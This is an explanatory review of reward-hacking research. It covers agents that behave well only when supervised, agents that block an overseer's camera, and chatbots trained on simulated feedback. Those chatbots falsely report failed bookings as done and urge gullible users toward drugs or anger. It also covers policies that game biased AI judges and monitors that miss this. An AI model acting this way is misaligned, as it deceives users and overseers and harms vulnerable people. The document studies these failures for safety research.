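An agent that maximises the proxy reward behaves well when supervised and takes the short route otherwise. It gains 3 points on average but loses 12 points of clean reward. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned this strategy.

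Leike and colleagues expected this result. They acknowledge that the test can seem unfair, because the agent never sees the score that the researchers care about, but reply that real reward functions have similar gaps. They also point out that an agent earns more reward by overcoming ordinary difficulties, such as a change in its surroundings, but gains nothing by correcting a fault in the reward itself. A better learning algorithm would therefore only find the short route sooner.

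Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with language models that received the board as text. The prompts explained the available moves but did not mention the goal or the rewards. Without any training on the task, all four models tested preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28 points of proxy reward and 13 of clean reward.

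Çağatan and Zhao treat this gap as an early sign of reward hacking, but the strategy table suggests it could equally come from a model that doesn't know the square is forbidden. The two rewards differ by 15 points for any agent that takes the short route when unwatched, whatever it does under supervision. GPT-5-mini's scores are close to those for always taking the short route.

Their training runs are better evidence. The researchers trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. All four started near the lowest possible scores, with no comparable gap between the rewards. After training, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 points of proxy reward and 10 of clean reward. The largest model reached about 40 and 25, although the researchers stopped that run before it had settled, to save money. An agent that always takes the short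 route cannot average more than 32 points of proxy reward, so the largest model had probably learned to respond to the supervisor's absence. Its clean reward was higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's, but its behaviour was closer to deliberate evasion in that it depended on whether the supervisor was watching.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration: the models settle on the short route before they discover the long one. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it. Poor exploration can explain why a model takes the short route in front of the supervisor, where doing so loses it 24 points. But in unwatched episodes the short route earns more, so even a model that had explored every path would choose it.

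### A camera that the agent can block

In the absent-supervisor task, the supervisor is present or absent at random, whereas the robot hand created the blind spot itself. Leike and colleagues mention an earlier gridworld by the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which the agent can block the supervisor's view. A later Google DeepMind experiment, the Camera Dropbox task in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses the same idea. The agent is supposed to score once by moving a block to its destination in view of a camera, but it can score twice if it first pushes another block in front of the camera.

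Ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original experiment's data, the trained agent did so 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent.

Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, but ordinary training reinforces it because the algorithm credits earlier steps for the extra reward that comes later. Farquhar and colleagues removed that credit with a method called MONA, which trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. An overseer who sees no good reason to move a block in front of the camera will not approve the step, even without understanding how it leads to extra reward. With a perfect overseer, camera-blocking fell to zero and the agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

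Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned its judgements from examples. The agent still did not block the camera, but in the best run it completed the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. These runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the agent may not have trained long enough to learn either behaviour. MONA also does not prevent exploitation that takes a single step, such as a chatbot flattering its user in one reply.

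### A judge who sees a few pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, limited the rater's view for a different purpose. They proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human who could not judge the question alone. To try the idea without language, they used pictures of handwritten digits and a judge that saw only four or six pixels of each picture.

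The judge was a small neural network, trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke and then left unchanged. Two players who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose the pixels that best supported its case. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

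| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, lie fixed in advance | With debate, lie free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The middle column is a demanding measure because the liar won on a picture if any of the nine false digits could fool the judge. In the last column, the liar did not have to name a digit at the start and won whenever the judge chose a wrong one. Much of the improvement comes from making the liar commit to one digit.

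With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. When an opponent searched for the judge's weaknesses, the remaining errors were successful lies that clustered on 8 and 9. A 5 could pass as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The judge's overall accuracy did not reveal this weakness. Irving and colleagues trace it to the rule that players could reveal only pixels of the pen stroke, which kept the honest player from disproving an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

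The players in this experiment chose each move with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations of the game against the actual judge, and they did not learn. The results therefore indicate which weaknesses a very strong policy could find, but not how soon a policy would find them in training. An honest opponent also answered the liar in every game, whereas a policy in ordinary training has no opponent to expose its tricks.

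Later work on debate moved to text and human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) studied open-ended debates in which the debaters could quote evidence and the judge could take part. In earlier experiments with questions about a text, human debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

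## Simulated users who reward harmful answers

A language model can act as a rater and, unlike a simple script, respond to anything a chatbot writes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They planted the bias by instructing some of these users to approve of harmful answers. In the best-known test, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful answers, and the chatbot learned to give harmful answers to those users while treating everyone else normally.

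The researchers chose user feedback because companies collect it for free and have a commercial reason to train on it. OpenAI trained on such feedback for its 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Four settings

In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling or drug use and want approval for giving in to it. In the booking setting, users ask for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails. In the advice setting, users are undecided about a risky action, such as skipping a medicine. A separate model predicts whether they will go ahead. If they do, they have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. In the political setting, users hint at their ideology and prefer answers that agree with it.

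Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 opening situations for these settings, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice. The chatbot trained in the main experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. The same model played the users in three settings, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting because they found Llama's users too unrealistic.

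The bias is easy to find in the prompts that Williams and colleagues published. For a therapy conversation about overspending, they told the rater model that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The booking prompt includes the line "The user doesn't like errors."

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

After each reply, the rater model gave a score from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so an even split between 8 and 9 counted as 8.5. They labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO does not need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the feedback companies receive.

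The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers kept the version with the highest ratings, as they expected a company would. GPT-4o-mini separately scored the conversations for harm, and these scores took the place of a clean reward. In the advice setting, the researchers instead counted how often users took the risky action.

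Before training, the chatbot showed almost no problem behaviour, except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The trained chatbot told a recovering heroin user to take "a small hit" before a food critic's visit, and told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medicine would make little difference.

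Williams and colleagues present the rates of harm as bar charts without printed values, but they do print the average ratings, which are the proxy reward:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Approval of a harmful wish | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | Replies that mention no error | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice | Replies that suit the user's mood | 8.4 | 9.5 |
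| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate the best conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. These results compare the model before and after training. A run with unbiased users in every setting would have shown more clearly how much of the change came from the bias.

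### How a failed booking earns approval

In one example, a customer asks a chatbot to book a table for two at a restaurant called Skyline Vista. The chatbot sends the request to the booking tool, which returns an error and a warning not to give false information. The customer sees neither the request nor the error. If the chatbot admits that the booking failed, the simulated customer tends to give a low rating. If it says that the table is booked, the customer can't check and gives a high rating. Over many conversations, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels therefore favor false reports of success over honest reports of failure. This is what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, except that the chatbot creates the false impression in words rather than by hiding a log entry.

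The chatbot learned two other ways to avoid mentioning the error. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more details. At other times it suggested that the customer might not want the booking after all.

A chatbot trained only on risky-action advice also learned to lie about bookings, and its booking ratings rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

Two details make the booking result less surprising. The tool never works, so the chatbot can't honestly report a success. The chatbot's instructions also describe the customer's blind spot: "if you don't mention the error, the user will not know". The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a chatbot to exploit a blind spot it has been told about, but not that the chatbot would have found the blind spot by itself.

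### When only 2 per cent of users reward harm

A user who wants help with an addiction might well prefer a hard truth to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of simulated users. One group, the "gameable" users, rewarded approval of their harmful wishes, and the other rewarded appropriate advice. The researchers tested shares of gameable users as low as 2 per cent.

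The average ratings show how the chatbot adapted:

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The chatbot trained only with gameable users encouraged harm indiscriminately, and other users rated it very poorly. The one trained on the mixed population got higher ratings from both groups than before. In a post with the same title as the paper, the researchers report that gameable users received about as much harmful behaviour when they made up 2 per cent of the population as when they made up a larger share. But their ratings rose only about half as much as in the run with only gameable users. One possible reason is that the harm measure counts every conversation above the midpoint of its scale, so it does not distinguish mild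 from extreme encouragement.

The chatbot could tell the groups apart because each conversation came with notes about the user, including character traits. The researchers had asked Claude to write traits implying that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. In a demonstration, the researchers gave the trained chatbot two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The versions differed only in their traits. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one to yell more often.

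This leaves open whether the word "gullible" did the work. In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable and the researchers changed the cues:

- In one test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullibility traits.
- In two tests, the researchers removed the notes and left only differences in the opening messages. The chatbot learned quickly from obvious differences but struggled with subtle ones unless it could also see the user's reply.
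- In the last test, both groups opened with identical messages, so only the user's later replies could give them away. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

The colour test shows that the cue does not need to mean anything. However, all these tests used a population that was 50 per cent gameable, and weak cues are much less useful when gameable users are rare. By the ratings in the table, switching from the original chatbot's answers to full encouragement gains 4.3 points with a gameable user and loses 5.4 with anyone else. If $q$ is the probability that a user is gameable, encouragement pays only when

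$$q > \frac{5.4}{4.3 + 5.4} \approx 0.56$$

When half of users are gameable, a cue passes this threshold even if it is only slightly more common among them than among other users. When only 2 per cent are gameable, the cue has to be about 60 times as common among them. Traits written specially for one group can easily differ that much, but an ambiguous opening message may not. The finding that 2 per cent is enough therefore applies to users with clear labels, and the tests with subtler cues do not show that it holds for users without clear labels.

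By the same figures, even perfect targeting of 2 per cent of users would raise the average rating by less than a tenth of a point, so a developer might miss the problem. The post argues that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, since a model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training data mentions the city. A service with millions of users could supply many such conversations.

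In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) warns that any information a model has about a particular user or annotator lets it exploit that person's weaknesses. Chatbots usually know nothing about the paid annotators who judge them, so training on their feedback mainly rewards tricks that work on most annotators.

### Safety data and filtering

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of comparisons that favour harmless answers. Even when this material made up 75 per cent of the training data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly.

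They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They gave it either a simple instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and filtering failed in two ways.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, and by the end of therapy training it was rejecting almost all of them. The chatbot still learned to produce them. The post suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from the conversations that passed the filter: if slightly encouraging answers consistently earn better ratings than neutral ones, training can push the chatbot towards much stronger encouragement than it was trained on. Removing every clearly harmful example does not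 remove that trend. The filter would be more useful if it blocked replies before users saw them, because it could recognise the extreme answers the chatbot had learned to give.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed much of the harmful behaviour. The researchers had given it access to the failed tool calls and told it that hiding errors was deceptive. The filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead. One customer wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After the tool failed, the chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first. Customers will eventually discover a false booking, but they may never learn that the tool failed if the chatbot talks them out of going.

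Carroll compares this to a game of "whack a mole", in which each detector removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive for another. The experiment shows one such replacement, but not whether repeated rounds would keep producing subtler tricks. That would depend on how well each new filter worked.

### What standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues then checked whether public safety tests would have caught the trained chatbots. One sycophancy test measures how much a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures how much its feedback on a text changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test gives the chatbot unfinished sentences and measures how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three:

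| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, 100% gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests detected some change in the political chatbot and in the therapy chatbot trained only with gameable users. They detected almost none in the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users, because the test questions did not contain the traits that triggered its harmful behaviour. The researchers guessed that adding those traits to the questions would produce much worse scores. The booking chatbot passed because none of the tests checks whether a chatbot lies about a failed tool.

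Safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores on all three tests but did little to reduce the harm, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the chatbot was safer than the original.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers asked a chatbot trained with 10 per cent gameable users to write its reasoning first, it occasionally described exploiting the user's weaknesses, but more often argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine. The chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts.

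### How realistic the users need to be

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users do not represent users in general, but argue that a small minority of such users is enough to cause the problem. They give plausible reasons why some people would reward harmful answers. These people may want validation, judge an answer before its consequences appear, be unable to see what the chatbot did, or try to corrupt it. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases fit their theory but are too few to show that the training was responsible.

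The argument is strongest for bookings, where every customer has the same blind spot, so it doesn't depend on a minority of users. It is weaker for therapy, because real people who reward harmful encouragement may not share any trait that the chatbot can detect, and their feedback is unlikely to be as consistent as that of a model following an instruction. The traits also affected the measurement, since on milder topics such as overspending, GPT-4o-mini counted encouragement as harmful only when it could see that the user was gullible. The researchers concede that acting on risky advice would lead to good experiences less reliably in real life. They suggest that a chatbot could learn which users are likely to enjoy themselves, but they tested a mixed population only in the therapy setting.

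*PRISM-X* (2026) gives another reason for caution about simulated users. They were more sycophantic than the chatbots, which were in turn more sycophantic than the real people they talked to. This difference is in how users talk, not how they rate answers, but it could still distort training that relies on multi-turn simulated conversations.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, because repeatedly deploying and retraining such chatbots would be expensive and possibly unethical. Researchers can study how manipulation harms people without training a model on their feedback. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Such tests could catch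 manipulation that the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks miss, but they would need to include the users, or the cues, that a chatbot has learned to target.

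## A known bias added to an AI judge's score

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments gave each reply a single score, which combined the reply's usefulness with its appeal to a planted weakness. Wang and colleagues scored these separately. In their test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), one AI judge scores an answer's quality against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second AI judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as a sentence praising the answer. If the answer has that feature, the model being trained receives a bonus on top of the quality score.

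### How the bonus reaches the policy

The training score is

$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{clean reward} + \alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The clean reward runs from 0 to 1, and the main experiments used a bonus of 0.5.

The policy learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that compares answers to the same prompt. The policy writes several answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose four answers have clean scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the worst one has the feature:

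| Answer | Clean score | Distance from mean (0.6) | Score with bonus | Distance from mean (0.725) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.8 | +0.075 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.125 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.125 |
| Fourth, with the feature | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.9 | **+0.175** |

The worst answer now gets the largest push. Training still encourages the best answer, but less than half as strongly as before, and now discourages the two average answers. Standard GRPO also divides each distance by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which rescales the pushes without changing their order.

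If none of the four answers had the feature, none would get the bonus, and training would proceed as if the judge were unbiased. A policy therefore cannot learn a feature that it never produces. If a feature appeared once in a thousand answers, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain it. The bonus also has no effect once every answer has the feature, because it then raises every score equally.

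### Eight settings, six with exploitation

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, on two datasets. VerInstruct contains instructions with constraints that a judge can check, and HealthBench contains medical questions. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, played both judges. The researchers planted four biases in each dataset, one per run:

- The lexical bias rewarded particular words. On VerInstruct these were "empower" and its relatives, and on HealthBench they were closing phrases such as "feel free".
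- The tone bias rewarded blessings and warm, reassuring closings.
- The self-praise bias rewarded statements that the answer was good or met the user's needs.
- The format bias rewarded a rigid layout, such as exactly three headed sections.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. In the other two, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the proxy and clean rewards stayed close together throughout. The researchers suspect that the policy did not discover the bonus in these settings because it too rarely wrote a warm closing when following instructions or a rigid layout when answering a medical question. They did not train for longer to test this.

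The researchers used two signals to date the onset. The first is the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16 per cent of answers earned the bonus. The second is the share of answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99 that contain the feature, as detected by a fixed set of text patterns. The researchers averaged both signals over five steps and found the first step at which both had crossed their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15 to 30 per cent, and took the most common result as the onset.

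| Dataset and bias | Onset (training step) | Range over the 12 threshold pairs | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |

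Most of the ranges are narrow, so the choice of threshold matters little. But the format bias spread so gradually that its onset could reasonably fall anywhere within 140 steps. The second signal is also less independent than it looks, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while one without it needs 0.99. The feature is therefore bound to be over-represented among high scorers.

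The last column gives the score on a benchmark close to the training task. The VerInstruct runs were scored on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and the others on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Every biased run scored between 3 and 11 points below the matching unbiased run. All three biased VerInstruct runs also scored below the untrained model, as did the self-praise run on HealthBench. Self-praise emerged last on both datasets and lowered scores the most.

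A general benchmark could have hidden the problem. On Arena-Hard, where an AI model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI evaluator shares some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

### Why some biases surfaced early

The onsets differ by a factor of seven, although the bonus was the same size in every run. Wang and colleagues explain this by how closely each feature accompanied good work early in training. They measured the association with an odds ratio:

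$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{s}{1 - s} \div \frac{u}{1 - u}$$

Here $s$ is the share of successful answers that have the feature, and $u$ is the share of unsuccessful answers that have it. An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If 10 per cent of successful answers and 20 per cent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, and the ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 means no association. Ordinary training reinforces successful answers and everything in them, so it helps a feature with a high ratio spread and hinders one with a low ratio.

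The researchers calculated the ratio over the first 60 steps, before the earliest onset:

| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how consistently one list falls as the other rises. Ranking both columns from lowest to highest and squaring the difference between each run's two ranks gives a total of 64, so the correlation is

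$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx -0.83$$

The correlation is strong, but it comes from only six runs. Chance alone would produce one at least this strong, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time. It also depends heavily on the two self-praise runs, which have the two lowest ratios and the two latest onsets. Among the other four runs, the correlation is only −0.4. In the HealthBench tone run, the bonus had probably begun to spread the feature before the measurement window closed, because onset came only eight steps later. This could have affected the ratio.

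Egashira and colleagues tested a similar idea with many more triggers. They repeated their arithmetic experiment with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen three-token phrase, and varied the phrase. For each phrase, they calculated a conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it were, according to a perfect checker. Common phrases that accompanied bad answers made training collapse, while those that accompanied good answers made it level off early. Rarer phrases still spread if they were linked to good answers, but those linked to bad answers died out before the policy could exploit them.

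An odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is. A feature found in one answer in ten thousand can have the same odds ratio as one found in a third of answers.

### How often the policy stumbles on the error

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured frequency directly. They reversed the CHERRL design by using AI judges with flaws of their own and planting the behaviour in the policy. The task was mathematics, and the behaviour was giving any of 14 useless responses that some judges mark as correct, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell into any of the 14 categories, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce each one at a chosen rate before training began.

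They predicted that the policy would first exploit the response with the highest exposure, the number of times per training step that the policy writes it and the judge accepts it:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{rate of production} \times \text{rate of acceptance}$$

The policy wrote 256 responses per step, so a response that it produced 4 per cent of the time and that the judge accepted 60 per cent of the time would have an exposure of about 6. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the response it exploited first had the highest exposure, but in only six was that response also the one the judge accepted most often. In four later runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two responses and made the policy produce the one the judge accepted less often roughly four to six times as often as the other. The policy exploited the more frequent response first in all four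 runs.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of those four runs, the policy later switched to the response that the judge accepted more often. In three runs without any planted behaviour, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps, even with the most vulnerable judge. This supports Wang and colleagues' guess about their two settings without exploitation. CHERRL adds the bonus almost every time the feature appears, so differences in exposure would come mainly from how often the policy produced each feature at the start.

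Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, a trick that the judge accepts may be the only answer in the group to earn the reward, whereas most answers to an easy problem earn it anyway. Lyu and colleagues calculate that training therefore reinforces the trick about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

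Discovery also depends on how many prompts reward the same error. In Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), *Wrong the Same Way*, a tiny model learned 64 multiplication problems from a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The accepted wrong answer was either different for every problem or the same for all of them. Before training, about 13 per cent of the rewarded answers were wrong. This fell to 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own accepted error, but ended at 16 per cent on average when all the problems shared one. The shared-error runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent.

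The researchers attribute the difference to the model using the same parameters for every problem. Accepting an answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on all of them, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared. CHERRL's bonus applies to every prompt in the dataset, the arrangement most favourable to exploitation.

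### How fast a bias spreads, and the size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues distinguish how easily a policy discovers a bias from how easily it exploits one it has found. They measure discovery by the onset of the behaviour and exploitation by its rise afterwards. In five of the six runs, the behaviour became at least 40 per cent more common within 100 steps of onset. The format bias spread much more slowly.

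Their explanation is that the layout was hard for a small model to produce. They asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, 300 times per bias, and had the biased judges check the results. The model produced the chosen words every time, the tone 99 per cent of the time and self-praise 95 per cent of the time, but the layout only 66 per cent of the time. The explanation is plausible but rests on a single slow run. A fixed three-part layout may also clash with the instructions in VerInstruct, many of which specify their own format.

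The researchers then varied the bonus in two of the settings:

| Bonus | HealthBench lexical: onset | Steps from 20% to 60% of answers | VerInstruct format: onset | Steps from 20% to 30% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 | 316 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18 | 301 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 | 262 | 143 |

A larger bonus brought the onset forward but had little effect on the speed of the spread, especially for the layout. The arithmetic of GRPO probably accounts for part of this. If the answers in a group are equally good and a share $q$ of them has the feature, dividing by the standard deviation gives each of those answers a push of

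$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The size of the bonus cancels out. When one answer in four has the feature, its push is 1.73 whether the bonus is 0.3 or 1.0. The size matters only if it lets a worse answer with the feature outscore a better one without it.

Some of the change in onset may come from how the researchers measured it. The layout reached 20 per cent of answers at almost the same step for all three bonuses (171, 171 and 169), yet its recorded onset moved by 54 steps. If the thresholds for the reward gap stayed at 0.08 to 0.12, a bonus of 0.3 would reach them when 27 to 40 per cent of answers had the feature, and a bonus of 1.0 when only 8 to 12 per cent did. The same behaviour would then count as exploitation sooner under the larger bonus. The HealthBench words did spread faster with a larger bonus, reaching 20 per cent of answers at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with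 the largest.

Wang and colleagues' figures show that features with lower odds ratios took longer to discover only when the bonus was 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, and not at every bonus size, as they state. With a bonus of 0.3, the layout had a higher ratio than the HealthBench words (0.88 against 0.79) but was discovered much later. The same is true with a bonus of 1.0, where the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87. The odds ratio may still influence discovery, but these runs do not show that it does so independently of how common each feature was.

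### Finding the onset from training logs

A developer with an ordinary AI judge sees only the prompts, the answers, the rubric and the total score at each step. Because CHERRL has a known onset, Wang and colleagues could test whether a detector would find that onset from the same information.

Their own detector, RHDA, is an AI agent that can read answers from any training step, run statistics and keep a record of its hypotheses. It typically compares early and late answers, picks a suspicious feature, and narrows down the range of steps in which that feature became much more common. The researchers compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read three answers and the reasoning behind them at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows each detector's total error over the six runs, except that the monitors' totals cover only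 the three runs in which they raised an alarm.

| Detector | Total distance from onset (steps) | Total distance outside the onset range (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
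| Simple monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Simple monitor that also saw scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

RHDA did better than Claude Code with the same underlying model, so its search procedure seems to have helped. Most of its error came from the format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, though that was still within the range. RHDA was better at dating the exploitation than at identifying it. In the HealthBench tone run, it was only seven steps late, but it described the problem as padding with commentary instead of warm closings. Claude Haiku's largest error also came from misidentifying the problem. In one self-praise run, it blamed the growing length of the answers and put the onset 302 steps too early.

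All six test runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often each detector raises a false alarm. A developer would also need to know this, because style and length can change for good reasons in a healthy run. The researchers could have checked it using the unbiased runs and the two settings in which no exploitation occurred.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning also struggled in Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, which planted loopholes in automatic checkers. The mathematics checker accepted any negative number, and the programming checker accepted any code containing the word "else". In mathematics, trained policies worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result, so the reasoning looked legitimate. The researchers detected this by cutting off the reasoning at various points and forcing an answer.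 A policy that doesn't use the loophole needs most of its reasoning to earn the reward, but one that does can earn it almost immediately. The method relies on the loophole requiring less reasoning than the task, so it would probably not detect a policy that solves the task and then adds a warm closing.

### How close the planted error is to a real one

To check the AI judge that supplies CHERRL's clean reward, two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, using the same rubrics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, which is reasonably close but doesn't show whether the judge favours some kinds of answer. Such a bias wouldn't affect the gap between the two rewards, because any error in the clean score appears in both and cancels out. A plateau in the clean reward is harder to interpret, since the judge could be overrating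 or underrating the answers the policy has learned to give.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided the problem by choosing a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. The policy, again with 4 billion parameters, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, citing the facts that decided the outcome. The program can work out which facts were decisive because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of facts. The researchers trained the policy on seven flawed versions of this reward.

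One version of the reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision and ignored unnecessary ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three would have done. Its proxy reward reached 0.94, while its true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87. Another version checked only whether the policy named the right decision. The policy already did this nearly every time, so all the answers in a group scored the same and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A version that used an AI judge to read the explanations did no measurable harm. The padding result held when Arunkumar and colleagues changed the model and the training software, though the size of the drop in true reward varied.

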